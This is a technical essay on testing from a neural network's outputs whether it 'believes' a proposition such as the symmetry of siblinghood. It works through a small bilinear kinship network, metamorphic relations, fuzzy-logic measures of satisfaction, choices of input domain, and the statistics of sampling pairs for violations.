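# Testing from its outputs whether a neural network believes a proposition, and what such tests miss

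## A network that judges whether two people are siblings

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in numbers, which may represent an image or text, and outputs other numbers. Engineers and researchers often say that a network "knows" what a cat looks like or "thinks" that Lyon is in France. These claims are vague until someone specifies what would make them true or false. One proposal is that a network believes a proposition if its outputs agree with that proposition on every input of the relevant kind. A black-box test checks for this agreement using only the network's inputs and outputs.

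The standard illustration is a network that receives photographs of two faces and judges whether the two people are siblings. Siblinghood is symmetric, meaning that if Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's. A network can judge pairs of photographs without anyone telling it that siblinghood is symmetric, so it may or may not believe this. The case is simple enough to work through with school algebra.

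### The smallest sibling network

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and a computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a number. The network takes two photographs as input, the first as a list x of n numbers and the second as a list y of n numbers. It outputs a single number, the score s(x, y), which should be high for siblings and low for strangers.

The blog post *Wittgenstein and ML*, the source of the example, uses about the simplest formula that can compare two images:

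s(x, y) = xᵀAy + b

Here A is a matrix, a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The expression xᵀAy is a sum with one term for each pairing of a pixel i in the first photograph with a pixel j in the second. Each term is the product of the two pixels' brightnesses and the matrix entry A_ij. Brightness at both pixels counts as evidence that the people are siblings if A_ij is positive, and as evidence against it if A_ij is negative. The formula then adds the bias b, which is the same for every pair of photographs and sets the level from which the evidence starts.

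The score s is the log-odds that the two people are siblings, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that they are to the probability that they are not. It can be any number, positive or negative. The network turns it into a probability by applying the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The post calls the network's output log-odds, but its formula has already applied σ, so the output is a probability. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, because σ(s) always rises as s rises, so two scores are equal exactly when their probabilities are. Still, it is clearer to use s for the score and σ(s) for the probability.

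The network can give a different probability that two people are siblings when the order of their photographs is switched. Suppose each image has two pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, and let x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1), A₁₂ = 2, A₂₁ = 1 and b = −1. In s(x, y), the only nonzero product is the one for pixel 1 of the first image and pixel 2 of the second, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. With the images in the other order, the nonzero product uses A₂₁ instead, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability is 0.50. If A₂₁ were also 2, both orders would give 0.73. Order makes no difference for any pair of images if A_ij = A_ji for every i and j.

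The architecture is the fixed form of the computation, which somebody chooses before training. Here, the network multiplies all pairs of pixels, weights the products, adds them up and adds b. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets within that form, in this case b and the n² entries of A. Larger networks also have an architecture and weights, and are usually arranged in layers, as Stephen Wolfram describes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, adds a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The architecture and weights together determine which function the network computes.

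Training finds the weights from a collection of labelled pairs, each consisting of two photographs and a label t, which is 1 for siblings and 0 for non-siblings. The procedure starts from arbitrary weights, computes the probability p = σ(s) for a pair, and measures the error, commonly with the cross-entropy loss, −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). This loss is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the small network, A_ij changes by η(t − p)xᵢyⱼ, where η is a small step size. This raises the entries for places where both photographs are bright if the probability was too low for a pair of siblings, and lowers such entries if it was too high for a pair of strangers. Repeating these steps over many pairs is called stochastic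 gradient descent, and it is the standard way of training networks.

Nothing in the procedure explicitly enforces symmetry. But if the collection contains every pair in both orders, (x, y) changes A_ij and (y, x) changes A_ji in the same direction, with the larger change going to whichever order currently gets the worse answer. Over many steps the two entries should move closer together, though they will probably never be exactly equal. A commenter on *Wittgenstein and ML* makes this point and suggests that one would have to say "close enough", or describe what happens in the limit of long training.

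### Belief as a pattern in the outputs

Under the post's black-box definition, the network believes that siblinghood is symmetric if s(x, y) = s(y, x) for all x and y that "look sufficiently like faces". This means that swapping two photographs of faces never changes the network's answer. The definition covers only faces because most lists of n numbers are visual static, and a claim about siblings doesn't apply to static.

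We can ask a person whether siblinghood is symmetric, but we cannot ask the sibling network, which only takes in two photographs and produces a number about them. Any view it has on the general question must therefore be found in the pattern of those numbers or inside the network. In the small network, we can look inside by comparing A_ij with A_ji directly, although A is already a large table. A black-and-white photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, which gives A about 2.5 billion entries. A network with dozens of layers has no single table whose symmetry would settle the question, and someone who can use a network but has no copy of its weights cannot look inside at all.

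*Wittgenstein and ML* also applies the definition to a different kind of machine, a program that reasons from written facts with the rules of logic. The program believes in the symmetry if, for any two names, it can derive that the second person is the first's sibling from the fact that the first is the second's. One programmer might write the symmetry down as a fact and another might add a special rule of inference, but both programs would believe it by this definition. The post also compares the small network with a second one whose architecture forces the symmetry regardless of training, and the black-box definition does not distinguish between them. This makes the definition useful for comparing different kinds of machines, but less useful for studying how a machine came to have a belief.

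Believing that siblinghood is symmetric is different from judging a pair correctly. Suppose that Ann and Ben are siblings, and the network gives them a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other. Both verdicts are right, but the network fails the definition because the two numbers differ. If it instead gives them 0.2 in both orders, it is wrong about Ann and Ben, but its answers are consistent with symmetry. The proposition concerns how answers to different inputs relate, so it takes two answers to show a failure. No finite number of matching answers strictly proves that the network's answers would match for all faces.

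### How working kinship verifiers are built

Researchers have built networks of this kind. Computer scientists call the task of deciding from two face images whether people are blood relatives kinship verification. Robinson, Shao and Fu (2020), in *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship*, trace it to a 2010 paper that used 150 pairs of parents and children. People judging those pairs were correct about 67 per cent of the time on average. Researchers studied siblings less until the release of Families in the Wild, a collection of more than 12,000 photographs from 1,000 families, with labels for brothers, sisters and brother-sister pairs as well as parents and grandparents.

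These systems usually have two stages. An encoder, itself a network, turns each photograph's pixels into a much shorter list of numbers describing the face, and a comparison stage turns two such lists into a score. Almost nobody compares raw pixels directly, because a pixel-by-pixel rule would need a very large table and would give a different score if a face moved slightly within the frame. Labelled faces are plentiful but labelled relatives are scarce, so developers typically take an encoder that has already learned to recognise individuals and adapt it to families.

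The simplest version involves no kinship training beyond the choice of a cut-off. As a baseline, Robinson and colleagues encoded each face as 512 numbers with ArcFace, an existing face-recognition network, and measured the angle between the two lists by cosine similarity:

CS(p₁, p₂) = (p₁ · p₂) / (‖p₁‖ ‖p₂‖)

They classified a pair as kin if the result exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on a separate set of pairs. Swapping p₁ and p₂ doesn't change the result, so by the black-box definition the baseline believes, without exception, that kinship is symmetric. Half the test pairs were kin, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The baseline was right on 57 per cent of brother pairs, 64 per cent of sister pairs and 50 per cent of brother-sister pairs. A system can therefore fully believe the general proposition and still be poor at telling who is whose sibling.

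A verifier with a trained comparison stage looks more like the small network. In *Deep Fusion Siamese Network for Automatic Kinship Verification*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) ran both photographs through two copies of one encoder with shared weights (a Siamese network). They combined the two resulting lists arithmetically, entry by entry, and passed the result through two more layers to get a single number. A sigmoid converted that number to a value between 0 and 1, and a threshold converted the value to a verdict. They trained on 102,789 image pairs of siblings (39,608 of brothers, 27,844 of sisters and 35,337 mixed), along with pairs that included parents or grandparents, and created an equal number of unrelated pairs. The counts in the survey show that the sibling images come from only about 3,600 distinct pairs of siblings. Of the two training losses they tried, the better was the same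 cross-entropy as above.

The network's symmetry depends partly on how it combines the two faces. If x and y now stand for the encoded faces, the combination that worked best for Yu and colleagues concatenates x² − y², (x − y)² and x · y. Swapping the photographs changes the sign of the first term and leaves the other two the same. The final score may also change, depending on how the later layers have been trained to use that sign. The formula alone therefore does not settle whether this network believes that siblinghood is symmetric, and somebody would have to test it.

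Huang, Strome and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the Families In the Wild Kinship Verification Challenge by Program Synthesis*, used nearly the same three ingredients but took the absolute value of x² − y², which removes the sign. They state that their combination does not depend on the order of the images, but that other models' combinations may, and that those models might do better by averaging over both orders. Their entry reached 79 per cent on brothers, 79 on sisters and 75 on mixed pairs, against 82, 84 and 80 for the best entry of that year. Designers of these systems therefore already treat order-dependence as a practical matter, though they have no reason to describe it in terms of belief.

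With other designs, it is harder to tell whether swapping the two people would change the verdict. Nazari, Ebrahimi Moghaddam and Borzoei (2025), in *Kinship Verification through a Forest Neural Network*, contrast verifiers that encode each face separately with those that process both faces jointly, and report that most recent work uses joint processing because it has been more accurate. *Kinship Representation Learning with Face Componential Relation* (2023) uses cross-attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of one face against the parts of the other. In *GeneFlow* (2026), whose training pairs include brothers and sisters, one relative's features guide a generator of facial features, so the two people's features are used differently. That design does not by itself guarantee that the verdict would stay the same if the two people were swapped.

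A network may also learn to detect shared lighting instead of family resemblance, because some kinship datasets contain relatives cropped from the same photograph. *From Same Photo* (2018) addresses this problem.

### The steps of a test

For any of these networks, a black-box test of belief goes through the same steps in the same order.

1. State the proposition, for instance that siblinghood is symmetric.
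2. Rewrite it as an output condition, a requirement on the network's outputs. For symmetry this is that the scores for (x, y) and (y, x) be equal.
3. Fix the input domain, the set of inputs on which the condition has to hold, such as pairs of images that look like faces.
4. Run the network on inputs from that domain and record every violation, meaning an input or set of inputs on which the condition fails.
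5. Run controls. One is a control relation, for which the proposition is false: parenthood is not symmetric, and a network that scores "x is a parent of y" the same in both orders has missed the difference.
6. Interpret the result, which includes asking which proposition the network has actually picked up and whether training or the architecture put it there.

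## Writing the proposition as a condition on outputs

The sibling network outputs only scores, so the first two steps of the test turn the proposition from a sentence about people into a condition on those scores. The natural replacement for "x is y's sibling" is the network's verdict on their photographs. The verdict is yes if s(x, y) is above 0, or equivalently if the probability p(x, y) = σ(s(x, y)) is above 0.5, and no otherwise. The logical words in the proposition ("if", "and", "not", "for all") then determine which combinations of verdicts are allowed.

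### Four propositions about families

Symmetry is the simplest case. "If x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" becomes a rule that whenever the verdict on (x, y) is yes, the verdict on (y, x) is yes too. Because the rule applies to every pair in both orders, a yes for (y, x) also requires a yes for (x, y), so the two verdicts must match. Similarly, if the outputs are probabilities and the rule is that p(y, x) must be at least as high as p(x, y), applying it in both orders makes them equal.

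Full siblinghood is transitive. Full siblings share both parents, so if Ann is Ben's full sibling and Ben is Cal's, then Ann is Cal's. (The rule can fail for half-siblings, because Ann and Ben might share only a mother, and Ben and Cal only a father.) The output condition is that if s(x, y) > 0 and s(y, z) > 0, then s(x, z) > 0, which takes three runs of the network to check. The three people must all be different. Otherwise z could be a second photograph of Ann, and the condition would require the network to classify her as her own sibling.

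There is no equation between probabilities that expresses transitivity, but there is an inequality. The chance that at least one of the first two claims is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, so consistent probabilities must satisfy

p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1

If the first two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the third has to be at least 0.7. Suppose instead that the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The verdicts are then yes, yes and no, which violates the condition on verdicts. But the probabilities are consistent with transitivity, because the inequality only requires the third to be at least 0.2. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of each of two claims can reasonably doubt that both are true. Whether this network believes in transitivity therefore depends on which version of the condition the tester chose.

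"Nobody is their own sibling" becomes s(x, x′) < 0 for any two photographs x and x′ of the same person. Testing only identical photographs is probably too narrow, because a network could learn to reject those and still make mistakes on two different pictures of the same person. The face-comparison baseline of Robinson and colleagues always satisfies symmetry, but it fails this condition even on identical images. Any list of numbers has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, the maximum, so the baseline classifies everyone as their own relative. Its developers might reply that they never meant it to compare a person with themselves, so the tester has to decide which pairs of inputs the condition covers before counting violations.

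Testing the proposition "Nobody is both the sibling and the parent of the same person" requires a network with two outputs, one for each relation. For any pair of photographs, the condition on verdicts is that the two are not both yes, and the condition on probabilities is that they add up to no more than 1.

Some propositions can't be written as a condition on a network's outputs. Anyone who understands the word "sibling" knows that siblings share a parent, but the sibling network has no output about parents. A tester with family records could require low scores for all pairs of people who have no parent in common. That would only check whether the network scores those pairs correctly, and passing would be equally good evidence that it believes siblings share a grandmother. Adding an output for parenthood would help only partly. The condition would then be that for every pair the network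 classifies as siblings, there is a third photograph it classifies as showing a parent of both. If a search finds no such photograph, the parents may be missing from the collection.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers already check relations between a program's outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. They use it when nobody knows the correct output in advance, or when finding it would take too much work. They call this difficulty the oracle problem. For instance, a tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program should return the same number for 1.2 as for π − 1.2 (about 1.94). The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives this equation as an example of a metamorphic relation, and reports that researchers have applied such relations to image classifiers and self-driving cars.

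*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a metamorphic relation. For a program that computes a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, it is a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2, that n inputs and their outputs must jointly satisfy. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, constructs follow-up inputs from them, runs the program on all the inputs, and checks whether the relation holds. In one of the paper's examples, a program that labels the sentiment of sentences should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". The tester can check this without deciding whether either label is correct.

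Symmetry fits this definition with n = 2, where the pair (x, y) is the source input and (y, x) is the follow-up. Transitivity fits with n = 3, and the third run is needed only if the first two verdicts are yes. The other two propositions don't fit, because a single run can violate them.

A tester can check symmetry on photographs of strangers without labels saying who is related to whom, which is the main practical benefit for a test of belief. The tester still needs to know which relations should hold. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of the 1998 report that introduced the technique, notes that it generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats a relation, such as the periodicity of the sine function, as itself a piece of knowledge. This is close to the idea that a network believes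 a proposition if its outputs satisfy the matching relation.

The two kinds of test differ in purpose. A software engineer chooses relations that a correct program must satisfy, so any violation is a fault. A test of belief can also use false propositions, such as that parenthood is symmetric, and finding that a network believes one of them is a useful result. A network can pass either kind of test trivially, for example by giving every pair the same score.

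### Three ways for outputs to agree

The strictest reading of "the outputs agree" is that s(x, y) and s(y, x) are exactly equal. This reading suits a mathematical proof about an architecture, but it is too strict for a trained network like the small one, where A_ij and A_ji are only approximately equal. Even mathematically equal scores can differ slightly when computed, because computers round numbers.

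A second reading allows a tolerance ε, so that the outputs agree if |s(x, y) − s(y, x)| ≤ ε. Software testers often do something like this. *DeepEvolution* (2019), a method for testing image-recognition networks, counts "any significant difference" from the expected output as a defect, which leaves open how large the difference must be. The third reading compares only verdicts, so the outputs agree if both orders give a yes or both give a no.

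Equal scores always satisfy the other two readings. But scores within the tolerance can still give different verdicts, and scores far apart can give the same one. The small network from the previous section shows how this happens, because there is an exact formula for the difference between its two scores. Swapping the photographs gives s(y, x) = yᵀAx + b. The term yᵀAx is a single number, so transposing it leaves it unchanged, and it equals xᵀAᵀy. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.) Subtracting one score from the other cancels b:

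s(x, y) − s(y, x) = xᵀ(A − Aᵀ)y = 2xᵀKy, where K = (A − Aᵀ)/2

Each entry K_ij is half the difference between A_ij and A_ji, so K contains everything in A that depends on the order of the photographs. If K is zero, the gap is zero for every pair. The converse holds if any list of numbers can be an input, because a photograph with only pixel i lit and another with only pixel j lit have a gap of 2K_ij. The converse can fail if the inputs have to be faces, because if one corner pixel is black in every photograph of a face, the entries of K for that pixel never affect a score.

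Suppose A has rows (1, 0.3) and (0.1, 1), and b = −0.2. Then K₁₂ = 0.1, K₂₁ = −0.1, and the gap is 0.2(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁). The table compares two pairs of images, where brightness can now go up to 2.

| | x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) | x = (2, 1), y = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the two orders | 0.1 and −0.1 | 5.1 and 4.5 |
| Gap between the scores | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probabilities | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.994 and 0.989 |
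| Gap between the probabilities | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Verdicts with a cut-off of 0.5 | yes and no | yes and yes |
| Verdicts with a cut-off of 0.99 | no and no | yes and no |

The second pair's score gap is three times as large as the first's, but its probability gap is a tenth as large, and its verdict doesn't change at the usual cut-off. This is because the sigmoid is steep near a score of 0 and almost flat near 5. For small gaps, the difference in probability is roughly the difference in score times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

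A tester who allows a score difference of 0.5 would therefore pass the first pair and fail the second, while one who allows a probability difference of 0.01 would do the opposite. Verdicts also depend on a cut-off that somebody sets after training. The two verdicts in a pair differ when the cut-off lies between the two scores, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 moves the violation from the first pair to the second.

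The measure should depend on the purpose of the test. If somebody is going to act on the verdicts, the test should measure how often they flip at the cut-off that person will use. To test whether the network's function treats the two people alike, the score gap is better, at least for this network, because it depends only on K and the two photographs. The other measures also depend on how extreme the scores are, so a network that is very confident about every pair would look symmetric even if its scores changed a lot when the photographs were swapped.

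Whether a score gap is large, however, depends on how much the scores of different pairs usually differ. A gap of 0.6 is large if they usually differ by about 1, and negligible if they usually differ by 50. For the small network, the gap also depends on lighting, since doubling the brightness of both photographs quadruples it. I would distrust any single tolerance that a tester chose without first looking at the spread of scores.

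### Degrees of satisfaction

A proposition such as symmetry covers a huge number of pairs, and a trained network will usually satisfy it better on some than on others. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, have ways to summarize these partial successes in one number. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that treats a neural network's output between 0 and 1 as the degree to which a claim is true. One of its example formulas states that friendship is symmetric: for all x and y, if x is y's friend, then y is x's friend. The paper mostly uses such formulas as training targets, but the same calculation can measure how well an already trained network satisfies them.

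The calculation needs an arithmetic rule for each logical word. For "if a then b", Badreddine and colleagues favour 1 − a + ab, partly because it works well in training. It is less suitable for measuring symmetry. A network that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 in both orders is perfectly symmetric, but this rule gives it only 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, because it treats the two answers as independent and subtracts the 0.25 chance of a yes followed by a no. The Łukasiewicz rule, min(1, 1 − a + b), gives 1 whenever b is at least as high as a, and otherwise 1 minus the difference, so in effect it measures the probability gap. For the two pairs in the table it gives 0.950 and 0.995.

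*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) illustrates the choice with the sentence "happiness is only possible with a coffee or a publication". If happiness has the value 1 and coffee and publication each have the value 0.5, the sentence is completely true under the Łukasiewicz rules. If the same numbers are probabilities of independent events, the sentence has a 75 per cent chance of being true. A degree of satisfaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to calculate it.

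"For all" needs a rule as well. Badreddine and colleagues combine the truth values a₁, …, aₙ of n samples using

1 − ((1/n) Σ(1 − aᵢ)ʳ)^(1/r)

where the exponent r, which is at least 1, sets how heavily bad cases count. Suppose one network scores 0.99 on each of 100 pairs, while another scores 1 on 99 pairs and 0 on the last. With r = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and both networks get 0.99. With r = 2 the first still gets 0.99 but the second drops to 0.90, and with r = 10 the second drops to 0.37. As r grows, the result approaches the lowest value in the sample, which is closest to what "for all" normally means. *logLTN* (2023) gives another option, multiplying all the values together. This makes the result depend on the size of the sample: a network that scores 0.99 on every pair gets 0.37 after 100 pairs and almost 0 after 1,000.

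The input domain also affects the result. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three inputs, whose truth values are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Only the last two meet the condition for inclusion, and averaging over them gives 0.75. If the condition instead goes inside the formula ("if the input is relevant, then …"), the first input counts as fully true and the average rises to 0.83. In a test of the sibling network, enough images of static could push the average close to 1 this way, however badly the network did on faces, so it is safer to leave those images out of the sample.

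### Formal accounts of a network's beliefs

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) assigns a network a whole set of beliefs, rather than testing one proposition at a time. It considers networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1, with a cut-off that turns the output into 0 or 1. Such a network accepts some inputs and rejects the rest, and a logical formula can describe exactly which ones it accepts. The network's belief set is that formula together with everything that follows from it.

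Aravanis trained a network to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1. He recorded its answers to all eight possible inputs at four stages of training. The network first output 1 for every input, then only for those satisfying "a or b or c", then only for those satisfying "a or b", and finally only for the correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 62.5, 75 and then 100 per cent.

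These belief sets describe which inputs the network accepts, so symmetry is a property of the whole set rather than a sentence in it. A set is symmetric in two inputs if exchanging them never changes the answer. In Aravanis's example, b and c were interchangeable at the first two stages. At the third, the network accepted b alone but not c alone, and at the end the two were interchangeable again. The network thus temporarily lost a true general belief while its accuracy improved.

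d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, offer a more general account that handles symmetry directly. They start with an encoding map, which links each state of the network to the possible worlds compatible with it. Their example is a network that looks at two images of handwritten digits and judges whether the first digit is smaller. One run settles the matter for one pair of images and leaves all other pairs open. Combining the runs for every possible pair leaves a single world, in which "smaller than" holds for exactly the pairs that the network accepts. The network satisfies a proposition if the proposition is true in that world. Applied to siblings, this is the black-box definition with agreement read as matching verdicts.

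If a proposition has no translation because nothing in the network corresponds to it, the network's outputs are compatible with worlds where the proposition is true and worlds where it is false. On this account, the sibling network therefore neither believes nor disbelieves that siblings share a parent.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense show that if any encoding map is allowed, any network can encode any set of sentences, because the map can link the network's states to the worlds where those sentences are true. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, under a loose enough interpretation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. They know of no general criterion for which maps are acceptable. The sibling network does have a natural choice of map, because training paired high scores with photographs of siblings. A tester who commits to that map before looking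 at the results can't adjust it afterwards to make the network pass.

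## Choosing the inputs and running the test

To test whether s(x, y) = s(y, x), a tester has to specify which x and y the condition covers. In *Wittgenstein and ML*, it covers all images that "look sufficiently like faces". That is clear enough for a thought experiment, but a test needs a precise rule for which images to include, and the same network can pass under one rule and fail under another. Given a rule, the tester can sample pairs at random, search for the pairs with the largest differences between s(x, y) and s(y, x), or try to prove that no violation exists.

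### How the choice of images affects the result

The small network's gap is 2xᵀKy, where K is the order-dependent part of its weights. As explained earlier, K must be zero for the network to pass the test on all arrays of pixels, but the network can pass on all faces with a nonzero K.

For example, the two-pixel network from the previous section has a gap of 0.2(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁). Suppose the two pixels show the left and right cheeks, and are equally bright in every photograph of a face. Then x = (a, a) and y = (c, c) for some brightnesses a and c, and the gap is 0.2(ac − ac) = 0. The network is therefore symmetric on every pair of faces, even though K isn't zero. An image with one bright pixel and one dark one would reveal the asymmetry, but it wouldn't be a photograph of a face.

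The same reasoning works for any number of pixels. The gap is linear in each photograph, so if it is zero for all pairs of faces, it is also zero for any images made by scaling and adding faces. K can still be nonzero in directions that these combinations don't cover, and training on faces does little to correct it there.

A tester who includes every possible array will therefore fail some networks merely for how they respond to visual static, but one who includes only passport photographs may pass a network that breaks down on holiday photos. There are four common ways to choose which inputs to include.

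The simplest source of inputs is a held-out dataset, meaning photographs the developers did not use in training. If training included each pair in both orders, it pushed the two scores for those pairs together, so testing on them would make the network look more symmetric than it is. The images are clearly faces, but the dataset is finite, and any conclusion about other faces depends on how the photographs were chosen. If the dataset contains few infants, the test reveals little about them.

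A second option is to start from a known photograph x₀ and include every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than some small amount. This gives an infinite set with a simple mathematical description, and almost everything in it still looks like the person in x₀. Most research on proving properties of neural networks uses sets of this kind. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such sets cover the input space only sparsely and give no guarantee about inputs far from a known example. Even a second photograph of the same person with their head turned slightly would fall outside the set, because many pixels would change by much more than the permitted amount.

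A third option is to use an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. The input domain is every image that the generator produces from values of z within a chosen range. This covers people who appear in no dataset, as well as changes of pose and lighting. Boetius and Leue also define sets of inputs as the outputs of a network, but they construct that network by hand to produce exactly the intended set. A trained face generator can only approximate the set of faces, and will probably miss some kinds of face and produce some images that aren't faces.

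The fourth option is to use a second network as a face detector. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a helper a specification network. Their main example is the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Stating this rule in terms of pixels would require describing every possible position, shape and colour of a stop sign, and anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect one. They therefore train a network g to recognise stop signs and rewrite the rule as "if g detects a stop sign, the car's network must output 'decelerate'". For siblings, g is a face detector, and the condition is that if g classifies both x and y as faces, then |s(x, y) − s(y, x)| ≤ ε.

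Xie and colleagues also tested a version in which g is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders tend to make larger reconstruction errors on images unlike their training data, so a large error is a sign of such an image. They checked whether a classifier of handwritten digits is always highly confident in its answers. When they allowed any array of pixels, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they couldn't find any that looked close to the original data. When they required a small reconstruction error, the counterexamples were much more recognisable as digits.

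### Relying on another network

Using the generator and the detector may be circular, because the test is supposed to reveal what one trained network has learned from faces but now depends on what another has learned from them. Suppose that neither training set contained people wearing veils. The sibling network might then behave erratically on photographs of veiled people, and the detector might reject the same photographs as non-faces, in which case the test would leave out exactly the images on which the network fails.

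Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, and preferably giving it a different architecture. This makes the two networks less likely to share mistakes, though the second will still make some of its own. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

The circularity is also less serious than it appears, because the detector has a different job from the network being tested. It only judges whether a single image shows a face, so it can't build the symmetry of siblinghood into the test. If the test reports a violation, a person can check whether both images show faces. Faces that the detector wrongly excluded are harder to notice, but a tester can estimate how many there are by running the detector on a varied set of real face photographs and counting the rejections.

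### Sampling pairs

The most direct test is to draw pairs at random from the input domain, run the network on each pair in both orders and count the violations. A single violation refutes the claim that the condition holds for all faces. If there are none, the sample gives an upper limit on how common violations can be.

Let p be the probability that a random pair violates the condition. The chance of seeing no violations in N independent pairs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is approximately e^(−pN) when p is small. Since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, this chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3/N, and smaller when p is larger. If the test finds no violations, p is therefore at most 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 independent pairs, that limit is 0.1 per cent.

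The formula applies only to independent cases. With 1,000 photographs of different people, a tester can form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, but these are not independent, because each photograph appears in 999 of them. Putting 499,500 into the formula therefore gives a limit of 0.0006 per cent, which is far too optimistic.

Suppose the network mishandles photographs of people with eye patches, and a pair violates the condition whenever at least one of the two people wears one. If 0.3 per cent of people wear an eye patch, about 0.6 per cent of random pairs are violations. But the chance that 1,000 random people include nobody with an eye patch is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and in that case all 499,500 pairs of those people pass. The large number of pairs doesn't help, because the tester has checked only 1,000 faces.

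A safe approach is to count only disjoint pairs, which have no photograph in common. A set of 1,000 photographs gives 500 of these, so the limit is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. The eye-patch example has exactly this violation rate, so the limit can't be improved without assuming something about the network.

| Photographs | All pairs | Disjoint pairs | Limit if all pairs were independent | Safe limit |
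|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5,000 | 0.000006% | 0.06% |

Transitivity needs three people at a time. The same 1,000 photographs contain only 333 disjoint triples, so the limit rises to 0.9 per cent.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, study the same problem for systems that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Suppose there are G people with one photograph each. Let V be the variance of the result for one pair, and let C be the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a person. If the tester uses every pair, the variance of the measured error rate is

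2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

The first term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of people grows. If G is 1,000 and C is just 1 per cent of V, the second term is about 20 times as large as the first, and the 499,500 pairs are equivalent to about 24,000 independent ones. In the worst case, C is half of V and they are equivalent to exactly 500. Fogliato and colleagues recommend an adjusted version of the Wilson interval, a standard formula, with G/2 as the minimum effective sample size. For 1,000 people and no errors, that minimum gives an upper limit of 0.76 per cent, slightly above 0.6 because their interval is two-sided.

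They also show how ignoring the dependence can mislead people. In one simulation, two algorithms with the same true error rate of 10 per cent were tested on 50 people with five photographs each. Comparing every photograph of one person with every photograph of another gives 30,625 comparisons, but the minimum effective sample size is 25. The intervals that treated the comparisons as independent were so narrow that a reader could have concluded one algorithm was worse than the other.

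Independent pairs are even harder to get for relatives, because members of one family look alike and often appear in similar photographs. Families in the Wild has 1,000 families, so a tester who takes one pair of siblings from each gets at most 1,000 independent pairs. The best possible limit is then 0.3 per cent, and it gets worse once the tester removes the families that the developers used for training.

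The limit also applies only to the mixture of pairs that the tester sampled. If someone has two siblings in a city of a million people, the chance that a random resident is one of them is about two in a million. A random sample of 3,000 pairs will almost certainly contain no siblings, so it will miss the problem if the network's answers depend on order only for siblings. A better test samples siblings, other relatives and strangers separately, and reports a limit for each group.

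Even a well-designed sample is very unlikely to find very rare violations. If the violation rate is one in a million, 3,000 independent pairs will all pass with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding a violation would require about three million independent pairs, or six million people. Somebody who wants to know how a system will behave in ordinary use can often ignore violations this rare, but the black-box definition requires the condition to hold for all faces.

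### Searching for violations

A tester can search for a bad pair, usually by gradient ascent. The tester starts with two images, calculates how the gap |s(x, y) − s(y, x)| would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the gap, and repeats. The procedure resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the inputs change.

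Calculating these gradients normally requires the weights. Without the weights, the tester can make a small random change to the images, run the network again and keep the change if the gap grows. This is a black-box test in the strict sense, but it usually takes many more runs.

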